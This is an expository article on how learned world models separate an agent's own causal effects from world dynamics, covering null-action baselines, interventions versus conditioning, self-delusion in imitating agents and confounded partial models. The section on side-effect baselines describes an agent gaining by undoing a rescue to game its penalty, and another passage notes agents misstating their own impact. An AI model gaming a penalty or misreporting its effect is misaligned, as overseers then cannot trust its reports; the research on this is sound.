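# Separating an AI's Own Causal Influence from World Dynamics in Its Learned Models

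## The question and its basic terms

An AI system that acts in the world learns from data that its own actions helped to produce. To predict well and to judge its own work, the system has to separate the changes it caused from the changes that would have happened anyway. For example, a robot pushes a block on a slope, and the block moves 5 cm. Without the push, it would have slid 3 cm. The world effect is 3 cm and the action effect is 2 cm. A robot that attributes all 5 cm to its push overestimates the action effect by a factor of 2.5.

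The example (without these figures) comes from Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DWM*, a paper on robot control. They define the world effect as the change that would still occur, from the same state and history, if a null action replaced the current one. A null action is an action that stands for doing nothing, such as a zero motor command. The action effect is whatever remains. Writing z for the state of the world:

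world effect = E[z(t+1) | history, null action] − z(t)

action effect = z(t+1) − z(t) − world effect

The two lines always add up to the total because the second is defined as the remainder. Zhang and colleagues call this a modelling identity and do not claim that the forces themselves add. If a push carries a sliding block further than it would carry a resting one, the extra distance is counted in the action effect by convention. The action effect also includes luck, because the first line is an average over many runs and the second describes a single run. A gust of wind that happens to help is therefore counted as part of the push's effect.

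The robot is an agent, a system that observes and acts. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy more exactly as a mapping from the history of observations and actions to probabilities over the next action. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the recorded data, and it may belong to a human operator, another robot or an earlier version of the same robot. A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next, usually given an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is, and Zhu's broad definition includes passive models that learn regularities from observations alone. A passive model trained on film of the robot at work predicts an average over the robot's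 habits. It may forecast the film very well, but it can't be used to predict the effect of a push. The Shanghai team is stricter than Zhu and holds that a useful world model has to predict how the environment changes under intervention.

### What counts as doing nothing

The 3 cm figure assumes that the robot's arm stays out of the way when the robot does nothing. If the zero command instead leaves the arm resting against the block and holding the block in place, the world effect is zero and all of the block's movement counts as the effect of the push.

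| Baseline | World effect | Action effect of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Arm withdrawn | 3 cm | 2 cm |
| Arm held still against the block | 0 cm | 5 cm |
| Average over pushing, withdrawing and holding | 2.7 cm | 2.3 cm |

Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, build their method on an explicit null action. Someone has to choose this action, though there is often a natural candidate, such as the one that uses the least energy or the absence of input in a video game. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I do that?*, reject this baseline because doing nothing also has effects. In their example, an agent near a bomb loses health if it stays put. A baseline of staying put attributes the loss to the world, although the agent could have avoided it by stepping to the right. They instead use the average over all available actions, as in the last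 row of the table, which attributes at least part of the loss to the idle agent. *Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2020) had already raised the same objection, with an approaching enemy in place of the bomb. Wilkins and Stathis call the objection a conceptual oversight. They argue that what happens to an idle agent belongs to the environment by definition, and that this fixed baseline makes it possible to measure the effects of other actions.

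The dispute over baselines seems to be mostly about which question to ask. A null action suits the question of what a motor command changed, while the average is closer to how people ordinarily assign blame. The baseline matters for a system that assigns credit or reports its impact, but a planner that only ranks actions can ignore it, because pushing moves the block 2 cm further than withdrawing the arm in every row of the table.

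Once a task runs over many steps, "nothing" needs a starting time as well. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines for penalising an agent's side effects:

- **The starting state.** The agent answers for every irreversible change since it began, including a diner eating sushi from a conveyor belt. It can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.
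- **Inaction from the start.** The diner's meal drops out of the account. But an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt now differs from a baseline in which the vase broke, and it gains by putting the vase back once it has the reward.
- **Inaction in place of the last action only.** This removes the incentive to undo the rescue. It misses delayed effects, unless one also simulates what follows from each version.

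Inaction isn't always a harmless reference point. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a system driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy that would avoid this by using a baseline agent that hands every decision to a human.

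### Seeing an action and setting it

Suppose a human operator has worked the robot for a month and kept a log. We can use P(outcome | action), the distribution of outcomes among cases where the action happened to occur, to describe how far the block went in the runs where the operator pushed. To describe how far it would go if somebody made the robot push on every run, we need P(outcome | do(action)), where do(action) means setting the action from outside, so that it carries no information about its usual causes. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. A reading of zero on a working gauge is good evidence of low pressure in the boiler, but forcing the needle to zero doesn't change the pressure.

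The same gap appears on the slope. Let the slope be wet in half of all runs. The block slides 4 cm on its own when the slope is wet and 2 cm when it is dry, and a push adds 2 cm either way. The operator pushes in 80% of the wet runs and 20% of the dry ones. Then:

average distance given a push = 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 cm

average distance under do(push) = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 cm

For runs without a push the log gives 2.4 cm, against 3 cm under do(no push). Anyone who subtracts one logged average from the other credits the push with 3.2 cm, when it contributes 2. In general, with u for the condition of the slope, a for the action and y for the outcome:

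P(y | a) = Σ P(y | a, u) P(u | a)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, u) P(u)

where both sums run over u. Only the last factor differs. The operator's habit makes a push a sign of a wet slope, and do(a) cuts that link. If the log records whether the slope was wet, an analyst can compute the second line from it, and the effect is identifiable: the available data and the stated assumptions determine it, given enough data. If the log omits the wetness and nothing else makes up for it, no quantity of further logs will help.

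A third, harder question is how far this block would have gone on this run without the push. The answer is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome is already known. Even perfect knowledge of every do(a) may not settle it. Suppose nobody can see whether the slope is wet. Runs with a push end at 4 or 6 cm equally often, and runs without one end at 2 or 4 cm equally often. The push might always add 2 cm, or it might add 4 cm on a dry slope and nothing on a wet one. Both accounts predict the same distribution of distances under do(push) and under do(no push), with the same average effect of 2 cm. But when a pushed block stops at 6 cm, the push added 2 cm under the first account and 4 cm under the second. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, states the general result that two causal models can agree on every interventional prediction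 and differ on what an action did in an individual case.

The choice between them therefore has to rest on something beyond the data. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses the example of a boat in a current. If propulsion and current act as separate forces, a change of action shifts the outcome by the same amount in every event, to a first approximation. One can then estimate the outcome of a different action by adding the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions to the outcome that occurred. In the slope example, this means assuming the first account.

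### Three sources of confusion

A model that predicts outcomes from actions does not necessarily capture what those actions cause. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives two requirements for interpreting such a model's predictions causally. The data must cover the actions in question, and there must be a valid argument that the effect is identifiable.

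**A hidden common cause.** A confounder is something that influences both the action and the outcome. Kaddour and colleagues describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, patients who get the expensive ones have worse outcomes. A system that learns from these records but doesn't know how ill each patient was will tend to recommend the cheap treatment for everybody. An agent can make the same mistake about itself if it treats its own choice as evidence about the world, and there is a formal theory of this error.

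**Actions missing from the data.** The support of a data set is the combinations of situation and action that occur in it. A household that has never turned off its heating in January can't learn from its own records how cold the house would get without it. Ten more winters of the same habit wouldn't help, but one cold evening with the boiler off would tell them a lot. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) give a precise example in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. In their toy world, one action resets a hidden coin, the other holds it as it is, and each step is followed by a noisy reading of the coin. A model that covers arbitrarily long runs of holding needs infinitely many internal states. But their controller never holds more than twice in a row, so a finite model can predict everything that happens while it is in charge. A compact model learned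 from such data may describe the controller and its world together, and be no use for predicting what would happen under a different controller.

**A feedback loop over time.** In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the data from which it later learns. Suppose a café puts its best-selling cake beside the till, where it sells even better. The owner sees in the next month's figures that it is still the favourite and keeps it there. By swapping the cakes around at random for a few weeks, the owner could find out how much of the demand came from the position. A recommender system runs a similar loop when it learns from clicks on its own suggestions, though some of those clicks would have happened without its influence.

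### How animals separate self from world

Animals face the same problem whenever they move. The standard terms come from Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, who in 1950 distinguished reafference, sensory input caused by an animal's own action, from exafference, input that comes from outside. Receptors in the skin don't distinguish the two, so shaking a branch may feel much the same as resting a hand on a branch that the wind is shaking.

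Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain keeps a copy of the motor command, the efference copy, and uses it to cancel the sensations the movement should produce. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes the experiment behind this idea. A fly turns to follow when its surroundings rotate, but this reflex doesn't interfere when the fly turns voluntarily. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the visual motion it received. Once the fly began to move, it circled continuously. Cancellation of a specific expected signal explains the circling, because with the image reversed, the copy adds to the input it would normally remove. If the brain had simply switched off the reflex during voluntary movement, reversing the image should have made no difference. Roger Sperry found similar circling in fish the same year and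 introduced the broader term corollary discharge for any motor-related signal that influences sensory processing.

Later work has filled in parts of the mechanism. Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, describe a single nerve cell in crickets that suppresses the auditory neurons while the animal chirps. In humans, the auditory cortex responds less to one's own speech than to a recording of it, but not when experimenters distort the voice in real time, so the signal seems to carry some detail about the expected sound. Job, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch*, studied touch, where the old puzzle is why people can't tickle themselves. Their 24 participants showed a weaker brain response to self-touch than to the same touch from outside. The response to self-touch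 was also weaker than the response when the same movement triggered the touch but the hands were apart, and brain activity differed between these two conditions before the touch arrived.

The evidence is less clear for vision. In *The effects of action-based predictions in early visual cortex*, van Kemenade and Muckli (2026) made the timing of images equally predictable whether or not participants triggered them, and found stronger responses to the images participants had triggered. They suggest that attention may be responsible, and they don't think their result rules out cancellation in general.

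A copy of the command records what the animal tried to do, but the brain still needs a model of which sensations follow from that, which is the hardest part. Wilkins and Stathis describe a two-legged robot that learned its model on flat ground. Because gravity was a constant part of every step, the model included gravity's effects in its predictions of what the robot's own movements would do. The robot coped with slopes on Earth, but they expect that it would lose its balance on Mars.

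### What goes wrong, and how one can tell

The operator's log shows all three kinds of damage. A world model fitted to it predicts that the block will move 5.6 cm after a push on an average slope, but the block will move 5 cm. Credit assignment, which estimates how much each action contributed to a later reward, credits the push with 3.2 cm instead of the correct 2 cm. *Look Back* (2026) argues that an ordinary world model can also add error from luck, because it simulates a new future for each action instead of holding the actual circumstances fixed. Finally, a robot that reports having moved the block 5 cm misstates its own impact, even if its sensors are accurate to the millimetre.

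The evidence on these errors comes in several kinds. Proofs show what a learner can and can't recover, under assumptions that real systems may not meet. In controlled experiments and simulations, researchers can replay the same moment with a different action and compare the learner's estimate with the true effect, though usually in a small and artificial world. Measurements on live platforms involve real people, but the null action is often hard to define and harder to carry out. With language-model agents, researchers can compare an agent's report of its work with the log of its actions, but this tests whether the agent reported honestly or accurately more directly than it tests the agent's effect on the world.

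## Theory of an agent that reads its own actions as evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. If the series is a recording of an expert at work, the model can also serve as an agent by predicting what the expert would do next and then doing it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that such an agent can go wrong even if the model predicts the expert perfectly. This happens when the expert could see something that the recordings leave out.

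### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Recordings of the expert show which box was opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand. Here θ is the box with the prize and a is the box opened.

A model trained on these recordings learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If it then watches the expert reach for box 1, Bayes' rule gives:

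P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

In each product, the first number is the chance that the expert opens box 1 given the prize's location, and the second is the prior chance of that location. The model is rightly certain where the prize is.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no evidence of where the prize is, so it picks at random, in line with its own predictions. If it picks box 1 and the choice is recorded like any other event, the same arithmetic makes it assign probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. Had it picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2 instead. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

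A random pick carries no information about θ, so the correct calculation leaves out the expert's habits:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 0.5

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

This happens even when the expert is imperfect. With an expert who is right 90% of the time, conditioning gives (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9, while intervening still gives 0.5. Only the first calculation depends on the expert's skill, so the delusion is worse when the model imitates a better expert and absent when the expert merely guesses.

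The false belief doesn't make the choice itself worse, because the model had no better option than a random pick. It does harm afterwards, because a model that assigns probability 1 to winning the prize calculates no benefit from a free look inside the box and a chance to switch.

The correct calculation depends on whether the choice affects where the prize is, which the recordings don't show. If a host waited for the choice and then put the prize in the chosen box, the recordings would look the same, but the model would be correct to assign probability 1 to the prize being in the box it picked.

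### The rule for many rounds

The idea goes back to Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*. They imagine a statistician who fits a model to data and uses it to simulate the next data point. She wouldn't count the simulated point as evidence about the source, because it came from her own model. But if the source then reacts to that point, she has to keep it as an input to make sense of the reaction.

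The rule for an agent over many rounds does the same with past actions:

P(next action | do(past actions), past observations) = Σ P(next action | θ, history) × P(θ | do(past actions), past observations)

The sum runs over the possible values of θ. If θ stays fixed throughout, the last factor is proportional to the prior P(θ) multiplied by the probability of each past observation, given θ and everything that came before it. Past actions still matter, because the same observation can support different values of θ after different actions. The factor omits only the probability that the expert would have taken those actions.

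Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates this expert starts by giving every arm a 20% chance of being the best. After a single pull, its belief in the arm it happened to pull is as follows:

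| | Own pull counted as evidence | Own pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 60% | 20% |
| After a payout | 82% | 43% |
| After no payout | 33% | 8% |

In the first column, the arm becomes more credible even when it doesn't pay out, because counting the pull as an expert's choice multiplies its odds against any other arm by six, and a missing payout divides them by only three.

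In one of three sample runs with conditioning, each twenty rounds long, the agent pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although only 5 of the 20 rounds gave a reward. In another it settled mostly on a different wrong arm, and in the third it found the best one. With intervention, the agent pulled the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds of all three runs. Three runs are weak evidence, but Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, had found the same pattern over 1,000 runs of a simpler simulation. In that simulation, an agent's own action counted as nine-to-one evidence about which of two worlds it was in, while an observation counted as only three-to-two evidence. The agent that used both sometimes settled permanently on the wrong behaviour, while the agent that used only observations always found the right one.

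The rule is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying things out against using what one has learned. Suppose the model gives a 70% probability that arm 1 is best and a 30% probability that arm 2 is. The rule mixes the two corresponding expert policies in those proportions, which produces the same behaviour as drawing one of the arms at random with those probabilities and acting for one round as the expert would if that arm were the best. Ortega and Braun derived the rule by looking for the agent that deviates least, on average, from the expert suited to the true situation, with past actions treated as interventions. They argue in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) that this derivation makes Thompson sampling a principled method and perhaps not merely a useful heuristic.

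But an agent can stay close to the right expert without earning the most reward. Ortega and Braun give the example of a machine that pays out only after k presses in a row of one button, which is A in one version and B in the other. A wrong press resets the count. A planner that maximises expected reward presses A k times, and the result shows which version it has. Thompson sampling draws a new hypothesis before every press, so it presses A and B at random and needs about 2^k presses to complete a full run by accident. For k = 20, that is about a million presses instead of 20. Their proof that the rule eventually finds the right policy also assumes, among other things, that any two hypotheses the agent can't tell apart recommend the same actions.

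### Words as actions

In a conversation, a language model's own words are its actions and the user's words are its observations. The hidden variable is what the people who wrote the training text knew or intended but didn't write down. Suppose the user supplies the first and third words of a text and the model supplies the second. To predict the fourth, the model should use the second word as context but not as evidence about the writer. Ordinary generation doesn't separate these two uses.

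*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who named a paper's author usually knew who wrote it. The model's next prediction therefore treats the guess as good evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and the model goes on to elaborate the mistake.

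The theory of self-delusion can explain why a model sticks to a false statement, but not why it first makes one. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the theory with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has said that the menu is tacos. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports errors that arose with no earlier answer in the context to mislead the model. A leading open model gave three different wrong dates in three separate attempts at the same question, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. The paper argues that the training objectives produce such errors even when the training data contain none. The two accounts are compatible, but we can't tell from the theory of self-delusion how much of what people call hallucination each explains.

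### Teaching a model when to condition and when to intervene

A trained network is a fixed function from a history to a prediction, and nobody can apply the do-operator to it afterwards. Ortega and colleagues instead build the distinction into the training. They use two kinds of error signal:

- **Factual.** The model predicts the next observation, the world produces the real one, and the model pays a penalty according to how improbable it thought that observation was.
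- **Counterfactual.** The model predicts the expert's next action and then draws its own action from that prediction. The expert, who can see θ, reveals what they would have done in the same position. The penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, whichever action it took itself. Only the model's own action goes into the history.

In the box problem, the model might pick box 1 when the prize is in box 2. The expert names box 2, and the model is penalized for having given it only a 50% chance. Then box 1 opens to reveal the frog, and the model is penalized again if it had predicted a prize. Over many rounds it picks the prize half the time, so predicting a 50% chance of a prize gives the lowest penalty.

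The same reasoning applies to longer histories. The model drew all its past actions without access to θ, so those actions give no information about θ beyond what the observations provide. The best prediction of the expert's advice therefore comes from treating past actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues prove this for a model flexible enough to represent that prediction.

The method needs an expert who can see the hidden variable and is available throughout training. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for language-model agents, in which an expert model criticises an agent's own attempts at a task. When the expert lacked task information that the agent never sees, such as the reference solution, success fell by 7.5% on average across three small models. The experiment didn't test for self-delusion, but the result fits the idea that an expert is useful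 partly because it can see what the agent can't.

Conversation adds a complication because the same word can come from the user or from the model, and the two cases call for different predictions. A history of three yes-or-no symbols has 8 possible versions, but 64 if each symbol can also be either an observation or an intervention. A model has to tell observations from interventions, and some evidence suggests that language models recognise their own text after post-training.

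### When the error goes away

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, has mostly worked without explicitly treating actions as interventions. Ortega and Braun addressed this objection to their own approach in 2008. They argued that almost all methods of adaptive control already intervene, even though they condition on actions, because the designer treats the action as a setting that selects the distribution of outcomes and the model doesn't represent why anyone chose it. An agent that learns about the boxes this way counts how often it found the prize after opening each one, and gets 0.5. This argument assumes that the agent's choices come from outside the model. That isn't true of a sequence model trained on a single stream of actions and observations, which also learns to predict the actions. Even in reinforcement learning, the error returns if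 the agent chooses a goal and then predicts which actions usually accompany it.

The error can also be too small to matter. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that imitates drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for invisible ice. The car doesn't have the forecast, so when it drives fast, it infers from its own speed that there is no ice. If a camera could detect the ice, the car's speed would provide no further information about it. Ortega and colleagues accept that the error may be similarly negligible in many practical domains.

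How informative the observations must be to correct the model depends on how consistent the expert is. Vuorio and colleagues expect the largest delusions when the expert is consistent and the world is noisy. If the expert never errs, the model becomes certain that its first choice was right, and no amount of noisy evidence can correct it. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) used a five-armed bandit and varied how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. An imitator that treated its own pulls as the expert's matched the expert in some settings, but in others it was still repeating its first random choice after 2,000 rounds. A small change in either error rate could move it from one outcome to the other. An imitator that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried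 any information.

So the observations must both reveal the hidden variable eventually and outweigh what the model wrongly infers from its own actions. In a simulated running task with a hidden target speed, Swamy and colleagues found that an imitator trained only on recordings did worse when it could see the last five steps. The longer history contained more clues about the target, but also more of the imitator's own actions.

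Douglas and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no expert, which is to train the model further on the results of its own actions. Their proof is short. A model trained on the expert's recordings learns

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | a, θ) × P(θ) × P(a | θ) / P(a)

which is 1 in the box problem. When the model itself plays, its choice is independent of θ, so the last two factors cancel. A model retrained on those games learns

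P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | a, θ) × P(θ)

which is 0.5.

An experiment tested this with a padlock of 15 switches. Ten switches each had a fixed correct position, and the correct positions of the other five changed from game to game. The model was trained on recordings of experts who always knew the full code, so it learned to predict that the lock would open once it had flipped the remaining switches. In a smaller version with three unknown switches, the model gave success a probability of almost 1 after trying four of the eight combinations.

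Retraining the model on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, reduced the measured gap between its predictions and the true chances from 1.39 to 0.18. The rate at which it opened the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so retraining mainly corrected the model's confidence. The original recordings were still useful, because a model trained only on random play opened the lock 0.05% of the time.

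The proof assumes that the outcomes come from the real world and that each game draws the hidden variable afresh, independently of the model's action. Both assumptions can fail in practice. If the model writes its own ending to each game, it will write that it found the prize, and retraining on those endings will confirm the delusion. Ortega and colleagues warn of the same problem in language models that learn from a web full of their own text. Keeping only the successful games is no better, because every choice in the remaining data leads to a prize.

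Some methods try to filter out a model's mistakes without outside feedback. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a language model generates an answer and then uses it as a hint while teaching itself, so a wrong answer influences the model only to the extent that it was already plausible under the model. This should help with careless errors but is unlikely to help with a delusion, which is entirely plausible under the model.

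Douglas and colleagues suggest that their result partly explains why training on human ratings of a model's own answers turns language models into better agents. It may, but a rater who doesn't know who wrote the research paper can't correct the guess about Maxwell. The researchers experimented with small models and simple games, and leave full-scale language models to future work. Practice on its own actions could also help a model for other reasons. It gives the model experience of the situations its mistakes lead to, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) offers another argument for it, based on noisy experts. An improvement after such training therefore doesn't show that the model had a delusion.

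Vuorio and colleagues combine an expert's recordings with the agent's own experience. The agent first explores and learns to infer the hidden variable purely from how the world responds. It then uses what it learned to infer what the expert knew in each recording. In a simulated moon landing, the expert knew whether the controls for the left and right engines were swapped and the imitator didn't. The researchers tested the method on this task and two others. On two of the three, it did as well as an imitator that could consult the expert during training, and on the third it came close. The method needs access to the environment and assumes that the hidden variable stays fixed throughout each attempt.

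### How this differs from confounding in records

Self-delusion and observational confounding, the error that made a push look more effective than it was in the robot operator's log, both come from a hidden common cause. The correction for both removes the link between that cause and the action. So it seems too strong to say, as Ortega and colleagues do in a footnote, that the two errors are unrelated.

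Still, either error can occur without the other. In the five-armed example, the model has the correct probabilities for the expert's choices and the arms' payouts, so none of its estimates are confounded. Its only error is treating its own pulls as evidence. An analyst who only studies the operator's log has no actions of their own to misread, but can still estimate the push's effect as 3.2 cm instead of 2 cm.

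A model trained only on recordings may face both problems, and it can't use counterfactual teaching. If the model opens box 1 and the expert in the recording opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Switching to another recording that starts with box 1 doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else that day. Ortega and colleagues stress that this isn't a shortage of data and leave the problem open. Vuorio and colleagues later proved that recordings alone can be enough if there are infinitely many of them, each is infinitely long, and in each one the expert keeps trying every action in every situation. An expert who always opens the right box doesn't meet the last condition, so the recordings never show what is in the other box.

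## Theory of what recorded data can reveal about actions

The expert who always opens the right box is one case of a more general problem. Two worlds can produce the same records and still respond differently when somebody sets the action from outside. A model that predicts those records perfectly may therefore predict the response correctly for only one of the worlds.

### Two pairs of worlds with identical records

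*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* proves this with two pairs of small worlds, in which the action and the outcome are each 0 or 1.

In one pair, the demonstrator never tries action 1. Action 0 always leads to outcome 0. Action 1 might do the same, or it might lead to outcome 1.

In the other pair, the demonstrator sees a fair coin Z that the records leave out, and always chooses the action that equals Z. The outcome might copy either the action or the coin, and the records look the same either way because the two always agree. Setting the action to 1 from outside breaks this agreement because it does not change the coin.

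| Pair | Rule in this world | Records | Chance of outcome 1 under do(action = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untried action | Outcome is always 0 | Action 0, outcome 0 | 0 |
| Untried action | Outcome = action | Action 0, outcome 0 | 1 |
| Hidden coin | Outcome = action | Both 0 or both 1, half the time each | 1 |
| Hidden coin | Outcome = Z | Both 0 or both 1, half the time each | 1/2 |

A single trial of action 1 answers the question about the untried action. The hidden coin is harder to rule out, because the records already contain action 1 in half of all runs. Someone has to choose action 1 without looking at the coin. One outcome of 0 would then show that the outcome doesn't copy the action. Ten such trials all ending in 1 wouldn't fully rule out the coin, but if the coin did determine the outcome, the chance of that result would be only 1 in 1,024.

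The same work calculates how much reward a learner can lose by not knowing what an untried action does. Suppose the familiar action gives a reward of 1/2, and the untried one gives 1 in a good world and 0 in a bad one. A learner that has only the records must behave the same way in both worlds. If it picks the untried action with probability p, it loses (1 − p)/2 on average in the good world and p/2 in the bad one. Choosing p = 1/2 minimizes its worst-case average loss, which is then 1/4. A perfect imitator never picks the untried action, so it loses 1/2 in the good world. A learner that sees the result of one trial of the untried action can avoid any further loss.

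### When a model can ignore the action

A passive model predicts the next state s' from the current state s without knowing the action a. By the ordinary rules of probability, the records satisfy

P(s' | s) = Σ P(s', a | s) = Σ P(s' | s, a) π(a | s)

where the sums run over actions and π is the behaviour policy. Let T(s' | s, a) be the distribution of the next state when somebody sets the action to a. If s includes everything that influences both the action and the next state, then P(s' | s, a) equals T(s' | s, a) for every action in the data, and

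P(s' | s) = Σ T(s' | s, a) π(a | s)

A passive model that fits the records perfectly learns the behaviour-averaged transition, the probability of each next state averaged over the actions the recorded policy takes. The model's forecasts can therefore fail when the policy changes, even though the world works as before.

A model that does receive the action can end up with the same average. Training rewards it for using the action only if that improves its predictions of the recorded data. It gains nothing when the action has no effect on what it predicts, or when the situation already reveals which action the demonstrator will take. In other cases, the gain can't exceed the uncertainty about the action that remains once the situation is known.

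Suppose a block moves if and only if an operator pushes it with a robot. If the operator pushes at random half the time, a model that ignores the action has a log loss 1 bit per step higher than one that uses it. If the operator pushes 99% of the time, the difference shrinks to 0.08 bits, which is easy to overlook in a model that also has to predict every pixel of a video. If the operator always pushes, there is no difference.

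The model's weakness shows when a tester tries both actions equally often. The model learned that the block moves 99% of the time, so its average error is now 3.3 bits. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* proves a formula that splits this error into two parts. Any model that ignores the action would have at least one bit of error on this test. The other 2.3 bits arise because the model learned the operator's habits, which differ from the tester's even split. Researchers have run tests like this on trained world models.

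Even a model that contains the right information about actions may not use it to choose between them. Some robot systems, called world-action models, first predict a likely future y from the history h and then infer the action that usually goes with it. Averaged over the predicted futures, their choices follow

Σ P(y | h) P(a | h, y) = P(a | h)

which is just the demonstrator's behaviour as it appears in the records. With unlimited data and perfect training, then, such a system acts no better than one that copies the demonstrator directly. With limited data it may still learn faster, because predicting the future is useful practice.

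The same two components can also answer a different question:

P(y | h, a) = P(y | h) P(a | h, y) / P(a | h)

A planner could use this to compare actions, but only when their effects are identifiable. That excludes the cases of the untried action and the hidden coin.

### Models that leave out what the agent saw

A learned model can be confounded when the agent that produced the data acted on information the learner lacks. Missing information alone doesn't confound a model, as *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out. If the agent knew no more than the learner does, its actions give the learner no extra information about the hidden state.

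A system can create this problem for itself by planning with a partial model, which is faster because it predicts rewards from a sequence of actions without generating the images the agent would see along the way. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that can stay at home or visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. The reward is 0.6 for staying at home, 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away.

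Suppose that in the past the agent hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies. A partial model that sees only "forest, hug" and the reward learns an average of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85

Hugging whatever turns up would actually earn

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25

Even the best behaviour in the forest, hugging only teddies, earns 0.5 on average. The agent should therefore stay at home, but a planner that uses the partial model sends it to the forest because the bear is a hidden confounder. Rezende and colleagues calculated the effect for 500 randomly generated policies and found that the model overestimated the reward by more as the past behaviour improved. They note that a medical model could likewise learn, wrongly, that leaving hospital makes people healthier.

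One solution is to predict every observation and feed it back into the model, so that the model knows everything the agent's actions depended on. This is slow when the observations are images. Rezende and colleagues propose a cheaper repair, which they call a causal partial model. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The agent forms an intended action z from everything it sees. Occasionally it carries out a random action instead. The log records both the intention and the action.
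2. The model learns how likely each intention is, and what follows each combination of intention and action.
3. To test a plan, the model draws an intention at random, the plan chooses an action, and the model predicts the result.

If the agent intends to hug every teddy and run from every grizzly, the intention reveals which bear is there. The model can then calculate

average reward under do(hug) = P(z = hug) × 1 + P(z = run) × (−0.5) = 0.25

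It also correctly predicts 0.5 for a plan that follows the intention, so the planner stays at home. Without the occasional random actions, the agent would never hug a grizzly, and the model couldn't learn what happens when it does.

The correction also worked with learned models. In a version of the forest task where the past behaviour was right 90% of the time, the ordinary partial model predicted a reward above 0.6 for the policy trained inside it, but the policy earned less than 0.6. A policy trained inside the causal partial model earned the full 0.6, as that model predicted. In a 3D maze with food placed randomly on one of two sides, the corrected model correctly generated food at the end of about half its simulated runs, while the uncorrected model generated it too often.

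A small z is easy to predict but limits the planner to plans that depend on the starting situation, past actions and z. A designer who wants to test richer plans can record more, such as the probabilities the agent gave to each action or its whole internal state. All of this requires access to the agent's internals. When the demonstrator is a human, the log rarely includes what they intended or why.

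### Ways to identify an action's effect

Several methods can recover an action's effect despite a common cause, but each needs its own assumptions.

**Randomising actions** removes the link between an action and its usual causes. The random choice must be independent of everything else that affects the outcome, and every action of interest must have some chance of occurring. The effect must also stay the same while the data are collected, which isn't guaranteed when a deployed model influences the outcomes it predicts. A small amount of randomness is enough in principle, but rare actions then take a long time to study.

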